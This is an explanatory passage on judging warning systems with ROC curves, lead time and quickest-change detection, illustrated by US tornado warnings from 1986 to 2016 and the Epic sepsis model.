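Forecasters often replace older evidence with newer evidence instead of adding to it. An hour-ahead forecast based only on the latest radar image may lack something that was obvious from yesterday's weather map. Its ROC curve could then be lower than the earlier forecast's curve or cross it.

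Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how much evidence a poor method can waste when warning of sudden collapse in natural systems. They compared a popular warning sign, rising variance (increasingly wide fluctuations in a population or a temperature), with a method based on likelihoods. That method fits one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing collapse, then checks which explains the data better.

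They used three records: a simulated population with 40 observations, a laboratory population of water fleas with 16, and an ice-core record from before a glaciation with 121. For each record, they simulated 500 stable series and 500 series approaching a collapse, then ran both methods on all of them. The table gives the share of collapses that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Record | Rising variance | Likelihood comparison |
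|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% |

Both methods used the same data. For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did about as well as raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the likelihood method's performance, because the simulated series came from the same two models that it fits. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case for both methods.

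The likelihood method wasn't always better, however. When Boettiger and Hastings required a 90% hit rate on the simulated population, its false-alarm rate was 55%, compared with 49% for rising variance. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the lemma assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and they had to estimate their models from a short record.

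Two of their ROC curves also cross. The water flea population was changing faster than the simulated one, but its record had fewer observations. Its curve was higher than the simulated population's at false-alarm rates above about 20% and lower below that. Neither record contains the other, so the lemma doesn't determine which curve should be higher. The curves for two lead times could cross in the same way if the later forecast drops the older evidence.

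A forecast that uses more data can still be worse. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2019) compares two forecasts of whether the next day's temperature in Hannover would be unusually high for the time of year. One came from a global weather model. The other multiplied the current day's departure from the seasonal average by 0.72 and allowed for random error. The weather model used at least 100,000 times as much data about the state of the atmosphere and was usually better, but for some definitions of "unusually high" the simple formula gave better probabilities than the weather model's raw output.

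The comparison partly changed when Siegert and colleagues turned the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts and used ROC curves instead. A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a model's probabilities are all twice as high as they should be, they still rank the days correctly, so the curve doesn't change.

**Comparing the same events.** Siegert and colleagues made forecasts only on days when the temperature was below the chosen level, because they wanted to predict the start of a warm spell rather than its continuation. The same rule at two lead times would select different days. Suppose Monday is hot, Tuesday is cool and Wednesday is hot again. A one-day forecast for Wednesday is allowed, because Tuesday was cool, but a two-day forecast is not, because Monday was hot. If the one-day forecasts did better overall, the reason might be newer evidence or an easier set of days.

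In the two-distribution example, suppose the forecaster gives an alarm whenever the probability of an event is at least 4.3%. A day ahead, this means a score threshold of 2.0, which gives 16 hits and 225 false alarms. An hour ahead, a given score is stronger evidence, so the forecaster lowers the threshold to 1.75 to keep the same probability. This gives about 60 hits and 397 false alarms.

False alarms have increased by three quarters, even though the evidence is better and the forecaster applies the same probability rule. Few cases of any kind reached 4.3% when the evidence was weak, but stronger evidence raises many more events to that level, along with more of the non-events that resemble them. A user who wants fewer false alarms as well as fewer misses has to raise the probability at which they act.

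### Lead time and event size in a simulated atmosphere

Bódai (2015), in *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, studied lead time in a three-equation model of the atmosphere that Edward Lorenz published in 1984. The model is simple enough that Bódai could simulate it for as long as he liked. One variable is the average speed of the jet stream, and the other two describe the eddies that carry heat between the equator and the pole. The model is chaotic, so two nearly identical states soon develop differently. Bódai ran it both on its own and with added disturbances, including random noise.

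An event occurred when the jet exceeded a chosen speed during a short interval, at a set lead time after the forecast. Bódai divided the model's possible states into bins and calculated the share of states in each bin that had led to an event. He forecast an event if the share for the current bin was high enough. He measured skill by the distance between the ROC curve and the top left corner of the plot, where there are no misses and no false alarms. It is 0 for perfect forecasts and about 0.71 for worthless ones.

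Overall, skill fell as lead time grew, until the forecasts were worthless, but at some lead times the forecasts were better than at slightly shorter ones. Bódai connects this with periods when the model is temporarily stable, so that similar states stay similar.

Bódai's later forecasts didn't have more evidence than the earlier ones, so this result doesn't conflict with the argument that more evidence can't hurt. Each forecast used only the model's state at the time it was made. If that state were known exactly, earlier states of such a model would add nothing to the forecast. But a bin gives the state only roughly, and a rough reading taken during a stable period can be more useful than an equally rough one taken later.

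Bin size strongly affected the results. Large bins combine states that lead to different outcomes, while small ones contain too few past cases to give a reliable share. When Bódai chose the best bin size for each lead time and jet speed, the recoveries in skill weakened in the undisturbed model and almost disappeared in the noisy one.

In another of Bódai's experiments, adding an observation made forecasts worse. The task was to predict whether the next peak in jet speed would exceed a certain level, using either the last peak or the last two. He compared two rules for giving alarms. The likelihood rule is based on how often the current state leads to an event. A more intuitive rule gives an alarm in the states that are most common before events. The table gives the distance from perfect forecasts in the noisy model, so lower is better.

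| Evidence | Likelihood rule | Most common states before events |
|---|---|---|
| Last peak | 0.357 | 0.390 |
| Last two peaks | 0.320 | 0.527 |

The second peak helped the likelihood rule and badly hurt the intuitive one. The intuitive rule's weakness is that common states come before many events simply because they are common. If most floods follow an ordinary damp day, a forecaster using this rule would raise alarms on ordinary damp days and ignore a rare pattern that nearly always leads to a flood.

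The choice of observations also mattered more than their number. With the likelihood rule, combining the last peak with one measurement of the eddies gave a distance of 0.259, better than the 0.283 from the last three peaks.

In Bódai's model, higher jet speeds, which were also rarer, were generally easier to predict than moderate ones, contrary to the common claim that extremes are especially hard to predict. This held at all the lead times he tried when he used the best bin size, but with fixed bins, higher speeds were harder to predict at some lead times. The noisy model also showed an exception at the very highest speeds, which Bódai thinks may be due to a shortage of data.

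The simple formula for Hannover suggests why extremes can be easier to forecast. The formula also works backward. If tomorrow is 5°C warmer than normal, today is on average 3.6°C warmer than normal, and if tomorrow is 10°C warmer, today is on average 7.2°C warmer. Ordinary days have an average departure of about zero, so the days before a large extreme are more widely separated from ordinary days than the days before a small one.

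Bódai suggests that this pattern may be typical of chaotic systems but doesn't think it is universal. He cites another group that studied several systems with a different measure of predictability and found that extremes could be easier or harder to predict, depending on the system and the lead time. Bódai's own forecasts had no model error because he built them from the system's past. A real weather model may represent extremes less accurately than ordinary weather, which could reverse the result. And because his measure uses the false-alarm rate, a forecast of a very rare event can score well even when most of its alarms are false.

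### How much lead time a higher threshold costs

When a forecaster raises the threshold on a continuous stream of scores, alarms come later and fewer of them are false. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, provides a formula for this tradeoff. It grew out of factory quality control, where a machine starts to malfunction at an unknown moment and an inspector wants to notice soon without stopping it needlessly too often.

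The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. After each reading, the inspector calculates the log of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if a faulty machine is more likely than a normal one to produce that reading, and negative if it is less likely. The inspector adds this to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

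Suppose normal readings average 0, faulty readings average 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then the reading minus 0.5. In this invented series, the fault begins after the fourth reading.

| Machine | Reading | Evidence added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Normal | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Normal | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
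| Normal | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Faulty | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| Faulty | 0.7 | +0.2 | 1.3 |
| Faulty | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.7 |
| Faulty | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| Faulty | 1.5 | +1.0 | 3.4 |
| Faulty | 1.8 | +1.3 | 4.7 |

The alarm comes at the third faulty reading with a threshold of 2 and at the sixth with a threshold of 4.6. The higher threshold gives fewer false alarms because a normal machine is less likely to produce a total that high by chance.

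Each reading adds −0.5 on average before the fault, so the total stays close to zero, and +0.5 afterward, so the total climbs. The average gain after the fault is the information per step, measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a fault by about 2.7. For bell-shaped readings like these, the information per step is half the square of the separation, so a d′ of 1 gives 0.5 nats and a d′ of 2 gives 2 nats.

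The number of steps needed to reach the threshold is therefore roughly the threshold divided by the information per step. The remaining question is how the threshold affects false alarms. If the machine is normal, a likelihood ratio has an average of 1, so the chance that it ever climbs to 100 is at most one in 100. CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every step and gives an alarm as soon as any of them succeeds. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out a theorem by the mathematician Gary Lorden that covers this case: if each test has at most a one in 100 chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps. The threshold for this is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. Putting the two parts together gives:

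average delay ≈ ln(average number of steps between false alarms) ÷ information per step

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, introduced this way of judging detectors and proved that no method can do much better when false alarms are rare. His measure of delay assumes that the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful readings. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limit for a milder measure that averages over the earlier readings. In 1986 George Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly the best method by Lorden's measure, at any allowed rate of false alarms.

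The logarithm makes very large reductions in false alarms fairly cheap.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay at 0.5 nats per step | Delay at 2 nats per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9 steps | 2.3 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 14 steps | 3.5 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 18 steps | 4.6 steps |

At 0.5 nats per step, making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the delay from about 9 steps to 18. Making them a hundred times rarer again would add about 9 more steps.

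The formula predicts these differences better than the delays themselves. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) simulates a related method, which uses a known chance of a change at each step, with the same readings as in the example. When the probability of a false alarm fell from about 0.00056 to 0.0000056, the average delay rose from 18.6 steps to 27.6. The matching formula predicts an increase of 9.0 steps, almost exactly right, but underestimates each delay by about four steps. According to the survey, the formula can predict the delay poorly when false alarms are not very rare.

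The information per step varies widely between applications. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that delays are long for faint changes, because the delay is inversely proportional to the information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which covers detecting when a language model starts making things up, estimates a much higher 3.5 nats of information per token (a word or part of a word). By the formula, a detector that gives one false alarm per 100 tokens would detect the change in about 1.3 tokens. But that rate means several false alarms in a document of ordinary length, so the unit of time matters, as it did for road ice and refrigerators.

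To apply the formula to an early warning, the forecaster has to turn delay into lead time. The delay runs forward from the first sign of trouble, while the lead time runs back from the event:

lead time = time from first sign to event − delay

Suppose a river starts behaving abnormally 20 steps before it floods, and each step provides 0.5 nats of evidence. If the forecaster accepts one false alarm per 100 steps, the average lead time is about 11 steps. Raising the alarm threshold to allow only one per 10,000 reduces it to about 2. Because detection delays vary, many alarms at the higher threshold would come after the flood had started and count as misses. If the abnormal behavior began 100 steps before the flood, the same change of threshold would shorten the average lead time by about 9 steps, but the forecaster would miss hardly any more floods.

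A forecaster with a fixed deadline can use the formula in reverse. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, considers this version of the problem, in which the user sets the delay and the statistician tries to minimize false alarms. At 0.5 nats per step, false alarms can be limited to about one per 8,000 steps if the allowed delay is 18 steps. Halving the delay to 9 steps makes them about ninety times as frequent, or about one per 90 steps.

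Better evidence can shorten the delay without raising the false-alarm rate. A second river gauge, independent of the first and just as informative, would double the information per step. This would halve the delay and increase the lead time.

All of this assumes that the readings change abruptly before the event and stay changed. Many warning signs build up slowly, so early readings are less informative than later ones and the delay is harder to predict. Some events have no warning sign at all. Boettiger and Hastings describe ecosystems that collapse after an outside shock, such as a sudden surge in fishing, or when a chance fluctuation carries them past a tipping point. The fluctuations beforehand look the same as those in a stable system, so lowering the threshold produces more false alarms without giving any real notice of the collapse.

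## Using a ROC curve to tell a changed threshold from a better forecast

In 2012, US National Weather Service forecasters abruptly began to warn of fewer tornadoes in advance and to give less notice of those they did warn of, but a smaller share of their warnings were false. The increase in missed tornadoes doesn't show that they became worse at forecasting, nor does the drop in false alarms show that they improved, because they may have recognized dangerous storms as well as before but wanted more evidence before issuing a warning. A ROC plot can test for this, because forecasters who only raise their threshold for warning stay on the same curve.

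### The record from 1986 to 2016

Brooks and Correia give these shares of tornadoes for selected years:

| Year | Warning before the tornado | Warning only during it | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1999 | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2013 | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

For tornadoes with an advance warning, the mean lead time was 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016, down from 18.8 minutes. The false-alarm ratio had been falling slowly for years and was near 75% from 2008 to 2011. *An Analysis of 2016–18 Tornadoes and National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Bentley, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) reports an official ratio of 70% for 2016 to 2018. The usual duration of a warning also dropped in 2012, from 45 minutes to 30.

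Lead time and hit rate can both decline while forecasters' skill improves, if the forecasters raise their threshold far enough. Torres (2018), in *How Close Is The National Weather Service To 1-Hour Tornado Warnings?*, noted declines in both and took them to mean that the Weather Service had not improved its forecasting. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the declines.

Brooks first used signal detection theory to study tornado warnings in 2004, and Brooks and Correia extended the analysis to 2016. They plotted each year as a point on a ROC plot, with curves for several values of the separation, d′. The points moved in four stages:

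- In the early 1990s they moved to higher curves, most likely because the Weather Service was installing a new network of Doppler radars.
- In the late 1990s they moved up and to the right along one curve, as they would if forecasters had lowered their threshold.
- In the early 2000s they moved to a higher curve again.
- In 2012 they moved down and to the left, and later years stayed close to the same curve. Brooks and Correia conclude that the threshold rose and skill stayed about the same.

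### Estimating d′ for 2008 and 2016

The calculation can be done by hand from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but the Weather Service publishes a false-alarm ratio instead of a false-alarm rate. Converting the ratio to a rate requires the base rate, p, which here is the share of tornadoes among cases in which a forecaster seriously considers a warning. Brooks and Correia assume that p is 0.1.

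In 2008, forecasters gave advance warning of 67.2% of tornadoes. Out of 1,000 cases considered, 100 would be tornadoes, and about 67 of those would have a warning. With a false-alarm ratio of 75%, there are three false alarms for every correct one, so about 202 in all. The other 900 cases had no tornado, so the false-alarm rate is 202 ÷ 900, or 22.4%. As a formula:

false-alarm rate = hit rate × ratio ÷ (1 − ratio) × p ÷ (1 − p)

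The next step is to convert both rates into distances, as in Mason's example. A hit rate of 67.2% means the threshold is 0.45 standard deviations below the average tornado case. A false-alarm rate of 22.4% means it is 0.76 standard deviations above the average case without a tornado. The separation is the sum of these distances, which is 1.20 when calculated from the unrounded values.

For 2016, the hit rate is 50.2% and the false-alarm ratio is 70%, which gives a false-alarm rate of 13.0%. This puts the threshold almost exactly at the average tornado case and 1.13 standard deviations above the average non-tornado case, so d′ is 1.13.

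The table also includes 1986 for comparison, using the same 75% ratio as 2008. The ratio was probably somewhat higher in 1986, so the true d′ was probably even lower.

| Year | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 8.7% | 0.72 | 1.36 |
| 2008 | 67.2% | 22.4% | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.0% | 1.13 | 1.13 |

Between 1986 and 2008, forecasters became much better at telling tornadic storms from others, and they also lowered their threshold. Between 2008 and 2016, the threshold rose more than halfway back to its 1986 level, but d′ fell by only 0.07. That is within the normal variation between years. With a ratio of 75% throughout, d′ ranged from 1.11 to 1.25 in the four years from 2008 to 2011.

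These figures are approximate because the ratios are rounded and the one for 2016 is a three-year average. The Weather Service also calculates the hit rate from tornadoes but the ratio from warnings, and one warning can cover several tornadoes.

### Why the hit rate fell further than the false-alarm ratio

Suppose the forecasters of 2008 had kept the same skill, with a d′ of 1.20, and simply raised their threshold until they caught only as many tornadoes as in 2016. Out of 1,000 cases considered, the results would be:

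| | Hits | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 threshold | 67 | 202 | 75% |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 104 | 67% |

Raising the threshold cuts the number of false alarms by almost half, but it lowers the false-alarm ratio by only about 8 percentage points because it removes correct alarms too. It also lowers the hit rate by 17 points.

Brooks and Correia get the same result from their own calculation. With a false alarm ratio near 75% and a d′ between 1 and 1.35, they expect the hit rate to change about twice as much as the false alarm ratio, and they find the change after 2011 consistent with this. One sentence in their closing discussion reverses the comparison, but their analysis and plotted curves both show the larger change in the hit rate. With the rounded figures used here, the actual trade-off was slightly worse than expected, because the false alarm ratio fell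 only to 70%.

So a manager who asks forecasters to reduce the false-alarm ratio by 5 points without giving them better evidence should expect them to miss about another 10% of all tornadoes in their advance warnings. The manager could easily overlook this loss by treating the two percentages as equivalent.

### The missing correct rejections

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that p is 0.1, because nobody records how often a forecaster looks at a storm and decides not to warn. The Weather Service doesn't collect that number, so Keene, Schlatter and colleagues leave its box in the four-outcome table empty in *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance Related to Tornadic Events*.

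It also isn't clear what the number would mean. Every quiet minute in every county is, in a sense, a correct decision not to warn, and counting them all would make forecasters look extremely skillful. If only one case in 1,000 were a tornado, the same 2008 warnings would have a d′ of 3.3.

Brooks dealt with this in 2004 by leaving out the trivially easy cases and assuming that tornadoes made up a fraction p, one tenth, of the rest. Glahn objected in 2005 that Brooks gave no rule for separating easy cases from difficult ones. Other researchers had proposed definite rules, such as counting one decision every ten minutes while the radar showed storm tops above 40,000 feet. Glahn also asked how much the results depended on p, and whether p might have changed over the years as some difficult situations became easy.

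In reply to the first question, Brooks and Correia say that the choice of p affects the size of their results but not the pattern. They think p is unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2, because of how well curves fit the points from groups of years. Brooks (2020), in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, repeats this view and notes that a larger p always means a smaller d′. Repeating the hand calculation with their two extreme values gives a partial check:

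| Assumed p | d′, 2008 → 2016 | Threshold, 2008 → 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.69 → 1.55 | 1.25 → 1.54 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 → 1.13 | 0.76 → 1.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 → 0.55 | −0.01 → 0.55 |

The threshold rises in every row, so the conclusion that it rose doesn't depend on the value of p. The level of d′ depends heavily on p, and so does the direction of its small change. It falls slightly in the first two rows and rises slightly in the third. "About level" is a fair description of all three, but the data can't show whether forecasters became slightly better or worse.

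Glahn's second question is harder to answer, because the finding that skill stayed level depends on p staying level too. If p was 0.10 in 2008 and had fallen to 0.08 by 2016, d′ in 2016 would be 1.28, an improvement in skill. If p had risen to 0.12 instead, d′ would be 1.00, a clear decline. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed. For example, better radar might let forecasters dismiss some storms at a glance, and those storms would then no longer count as difficult cases. This is less of a worry for 2012 than for the whole 31 years, because the hit rate dropped within a year or two and p would have had to change just as fast to hide a change in skill.

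### Other explanations for the change

More difficult storms do not seem to explain why the hit rate fell after 2011. Brooks and Correia found that the mix of weak and strong tornadoes and the time they spent on the ground were much the same before and after. The small difference in strength explains less than 10% of the fall. There were fewer large outbreaks in the later years, and earlier research had found that forecasters miss fewer tornadoes and issue fewer false alarms on outbreak days. But fewer outbreaks should also have increased the false-alarm ratio, which fell.

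The drop in warning length from 45 minutes to 30 is a more serious complication because it came in the same year. Suppose a forecaster issues a warning at 5:00 and a tornado forms at 5:35. A 45-minute warning is still in force, so it counts as a hit with 35 minutes of lead time. A 30-minute warning has expired, so it counts as a false alarm and the tornado as a miss. If the forecaster renews the 30-minute warning at 5:30, the tornado counts as a hit, but the first warning is still a false alarm, and the lead time is only five minutes if it is measured from the new warning.

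Shorter warnings can therefore explain part of the fall in both hit rate and lead time, and Brooks and Correia say they contributed to both. This makes the shorter lead times weaker evidence of a higher threshold. But in the example, the shorter warning also produces an extra false alarm, so the change in duration alone should have raised the false-alarm ratio. Since the ratio fell, something else must have changed too, and a higher threshold is consistent with that fall.

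Two other findings support this conclusion. The share of tornadoes that received a warning only after they had formed jumped in 2012, and from 2012 to 2016 it was almost 40% above the level predicted from the earlier trend. If forecasters waited for more evidence, this share would rise, but it would also rise if they renewed expired warnings too late. The Weather Service's severe thunderstorm warnings, which had no comparable campaign against false alarms, changed little in 2012. This suggests that the cause was specific to tornadoes.

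Brooks and Correia think forecasters were responding to calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. They infer this from the timing and pattern of the statistics, and have no direct evidence of what forecasters were thinking. In their data, the hit rate fell most for weak tornadoes, for which the evidence is most likely to fall just short of a raised threshold.

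### The performance diagram

The performance diagram, which Paul Roebber introduced in 2009, has the hit rate on the vertical axis, like a ROC plot, but precision on the horizontal axis instead of the false-alarm rate. Neither measure uses correct rejections, so nobody has to guess p. Perfect forecasts are in the top right corner.

The diagram also has two sets of guide lines. Straight lines from the bottom left corner join points with the same bias, which is the number of alarms divided by the number of events. Curved lines join points with the same critical success index, or CSI:

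CSI = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

This is accuracy with the correct rejections left out. It can also be calculated from the two published rates:

CSI = 1 ÷ (1/precision + 1/hit rate − 1)

The first two rows of this table show the real figures for 2008 and 2016. The third shows the hypothetical case from earlier, in which the 2008 forecasters raised their threshold with no change in skill.

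| | Hit rate | Precision | Bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 67% | 25% | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 2008 with a higher threshold | 50% | 33% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The fall in bias, from about 2.7 warnings per tornado in 2008 to 1.7 in 2016, is good evidence of a higher threshold. The CSI barely changed, which is why Brooks and Correia draw the same conclusion from this diagram as from the ROC plot.

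But CSI can rise even when forecasters are no better at recognizing tornadoes, as it does in the third row, from 0.22 to 0.25. Brooks explains that, for a given d′, CSI is highest when the bias is near 1, so forecasters who issue too many warnings can improve their CSI just by issuing fewer. Brooks and Correia therefore prefer d′ for tracking skill, despite its dependence on p. It is sensible to calculate both CSI and d′. If they disagree, the change in skill is probably too small to be sure of.

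CSI values for different tasks are not comparable either. Finley's forecasts of 1884 have a CSI of 28 ÷ 123, or 0.23, the same as the Weather Service's in 2016. But Finley forecast for whole districts over eight hours or more, while modern forecasters have to pick out the right storm.

Chance affects where the points fall on the diagram. In its explanation of Roebber's method, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research group, recommends drawing 1,000 random samples from the original table of outcomes and marking the range that contains 95% of the results. Keene and colleagues counted 15,393 tornadoes in just under eleven years, or about 1,400 a year. With 1,400 tornadoes, a hit rate of 50% is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, far less than the fall after 2011. The true uncertainty is larger, because tornadoes come in outbreaks and a single bad day can produce many misses.

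**Moving along a curve.** In *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues used the diagram to compare thresholds for TORP, a machine-learning program that estimates the probability of a tornado from radar data. They ran TORP on storms for which forecasters had issued tornado warnings in 2018. About 35% of these warnings were correct, so flagging every one of these storms would give a precision of about 35%.

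With a threshold of 20%, TORP flagged nearly all the tornadoes, but its precision was only slightly above 35%. With a threshold of 30%, it caught about 80% of them with a precision near 40%, and with a threshold of 40%, about 60% with a precision just over 40%. Holiday and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the speed of rotation in the storm. Raising that threshold from 30 to 45 knots reduced the hit rate from about 70% to 20% but left precision near 40%. Raising a threshold doesn't always reduce the share of warnings that are false alarms, and plotting several thresholds quickly shows where it stops helping.

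Even in this study, defining a correct rejection was difficult. Holiday and colleagues considered counting every severe thunderstorm warning without a tornado as one, but there were so many in 2018 that the base rate would have been extremely low.

**Moving to a better curve.** Before a warning, the Weather Service may issue a tornado watch, which covers a much larger area for about six hours. Keene and colleagues found that from 1997 to 2007, the hit rate was 33 percentage points higher for tornadoes under a watch than for those without one, and the false-alarm ratio was 8 points lower. Both errors were lower under a watch, so a different threshold alone can't explain the gap. This doesn't prove that watches help forecasters, because the Weather Service issues them when conditions favor tornadoes. Storms under a watch may therefore be easier to judge, and more of them produce tornadoes.

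Bentley and colleagues studied the radar data behind 6,881 warnings to find ways to reduce both missed tornadoes and false alarms. After correcting some of the records, they put the hit rate for 2016 to 2018 at 62% and the false-alarm ratio at 69%. They estimate that forecasters could have improved both by warning whenever rotation reached 30 knots in an environment that allowed tornadoes. Holiday and colleagues quote the estimated results as a 68% hit rate and a 63% false-alarm ratio.

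With p at 0.1, that would raise d′ from about 1.3 to 1.6, a large improvement. But for tornadoes forecasters missed, Bentley and colleagues measured the strongest rotation during the tornado. Some of those storms may have reached 30 knots only after the tornado had formed, too late for an advance warning. The rule might therefore catch more tornadoes without giving more people time to shelter.

### Performance since 2016

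The decline in the hit rate has lasted. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Commerce Department's Inspector General, compares the warnings with three official goals: a hit rate of at least 72%, a false-alarm ratio of at most 71% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. In the twelve years after fiscal year 2011, the Weather Service met the false-alarm goal nine times and never met the other two. It did meet the lead-time goal for the most damaging tornadoes, those rated 3 or higher.

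Bewley and colleagues could not establish why performance had declined. Their interviewees acknowledged the decline, and the evaluation cites Brooks and Correia's explanation as consistent with it.

Under the signal detection model, the goals themselves seem to be part of the difficulty. From 2016 to 2018, the official hit rate was 58% and the false-alarm ratio was 70%. The official hit rate gives partial credit for tornadoes with a warning for only part of their path, so it is higher than the share with an advance warning. With p at 0.1, d′ is 1.24. Forecasters with that skill could reach a hit rate of 72% by lowering their threshold, but their false-alarm ratio would rise to about 76% and they would miss that goal instead. With p at 0.05 or 0.2, the ratio would be 79% or 73%, still above the limit. Meeting both goals with p at 0.1 would take a d′ of about 1.44, and changing the threshold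 does not raise d′. For this reason, Brooks and Correia recommend setting goals for hits and false alarms together.

The same analysis could help explain another of the evaluation's findings, that local forecast offices differed widely in their hit rates and false-alarm ratios between 2017 and 2022, even where tornadoes were about equally common. Bewley and colleagues suggest that experience, training and staffing may play a part but do not identify the cause. Some offices may just have a higher threshold than others. An office with fewer hits and fewer false alarms than its neighbor may be equally skilled, but one with fewer hits and more false alarms probably needs better radar coverage or training.

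More recent concerns are about forecasting skill rather than the threshold. Dineen (2026) reports in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* that more than 1,000 people left the Weather Service's parent agency in 2025 through firings and buyouts. In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast gave no chance of any. Several weather balloon launches in the region had been late or missed that morning, possibly because of staff shortages. Losing balloon data would leave forecasters with weaker evidence, which would lower the ROC curve. But this was one forecast, and an agency spokesperson said the agency's weather models showed no sign of getting worse.

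Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, describes further problems that October, including a New Mexico tornado that was clear on radar but received no warning, and argues that they are not specifically due to the recent cuts. A list of missed tornadoes can't show whether skill has declined, because a higher warning threshold also produces misses. To distinguish the two, we would also need the false alarms from the same period.

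The Warn-on-Forecast System, developed by the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), is an attempt to raise the curve by predicting dangerous storms earlier than radar alone allows. The Weather Service began using it on a trial basis in 2025. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* reports that in March of that year, forecasters with access to the system alerted emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. That is several times the usual lead time, but a hit rate or false-alarm ratio can't be calculated from one success. Finding out whether the system improves on current warnings would require counting how often forecasters gave similar alerts and no tornado came, and how many tornadoes they missed at the same lead time.

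## Testing each lead time separately: hospital sepsis alarms

In the Weather Service's older records, each tornado has a single lead time, but a hospital patient may get hundreds of risk scores over several days, some long before an illness starts and some long after. Many hospitals use such scores to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its organs, because early treatment saves lives. Researchers often summarize all of a model's scores in one AUC, which can hide how well the model works at the lead times when a warning would help.

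### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes medical-record software used for about half of US patients. The first version of its sepsis model gave each hospital patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where a score of 6 or more triggered an alarm. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of the stays, or 4.9%.

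The researchers took the highest score from each stay and checked how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest. They did this three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Hit rate | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | about 21% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | about 22% |
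| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | about 19% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The false-alarm rate stayed near 20% while the hit rate fell by three quarters, so precision fell too. A higher threshold would have lowered both rates. In the bottom row, the two rates are about equal, so those alarms were no better than chance.

The AUC of 0.87 is the least useful of the three, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. It means there was an 87% chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher top score than a patient without it. Becker's Hospital Review misread this figure when it reported that the model "correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time". The model set off an alarm for 79% of patients with sepsis.

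### Why the early scores did worse

Early scores could be worse for several reasons. The body may show few signs of sepsis at first, and the hospital has done fewer tests by then. Later scores may also benefit from inputs that reveal what the doctors already think. For example, the model used antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection. A score that rises after the order may look like a good prediction, but the doctor doesn't need it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage.

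Leakage was a real possibility at Michigan, because in 85% of the sepsis cases a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

Kamran and colleagues ran several checks to separate these explanations. To test the effect of having less data, they divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders their records contained when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. But the gap was smaller for patients with more data, which suggests that the shortage explains part of it.

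They also built a simple model that couldn't see doctors' orders. It used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits.

| Scores counted | Epic's model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The simple model's AUC fell by 0.09, although it had no orders to learn from. Weaker evidence and less data can explain that fall. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, and leakage could account for the extra 0.06. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that leakage was not the main reason Epic's AUC fell.

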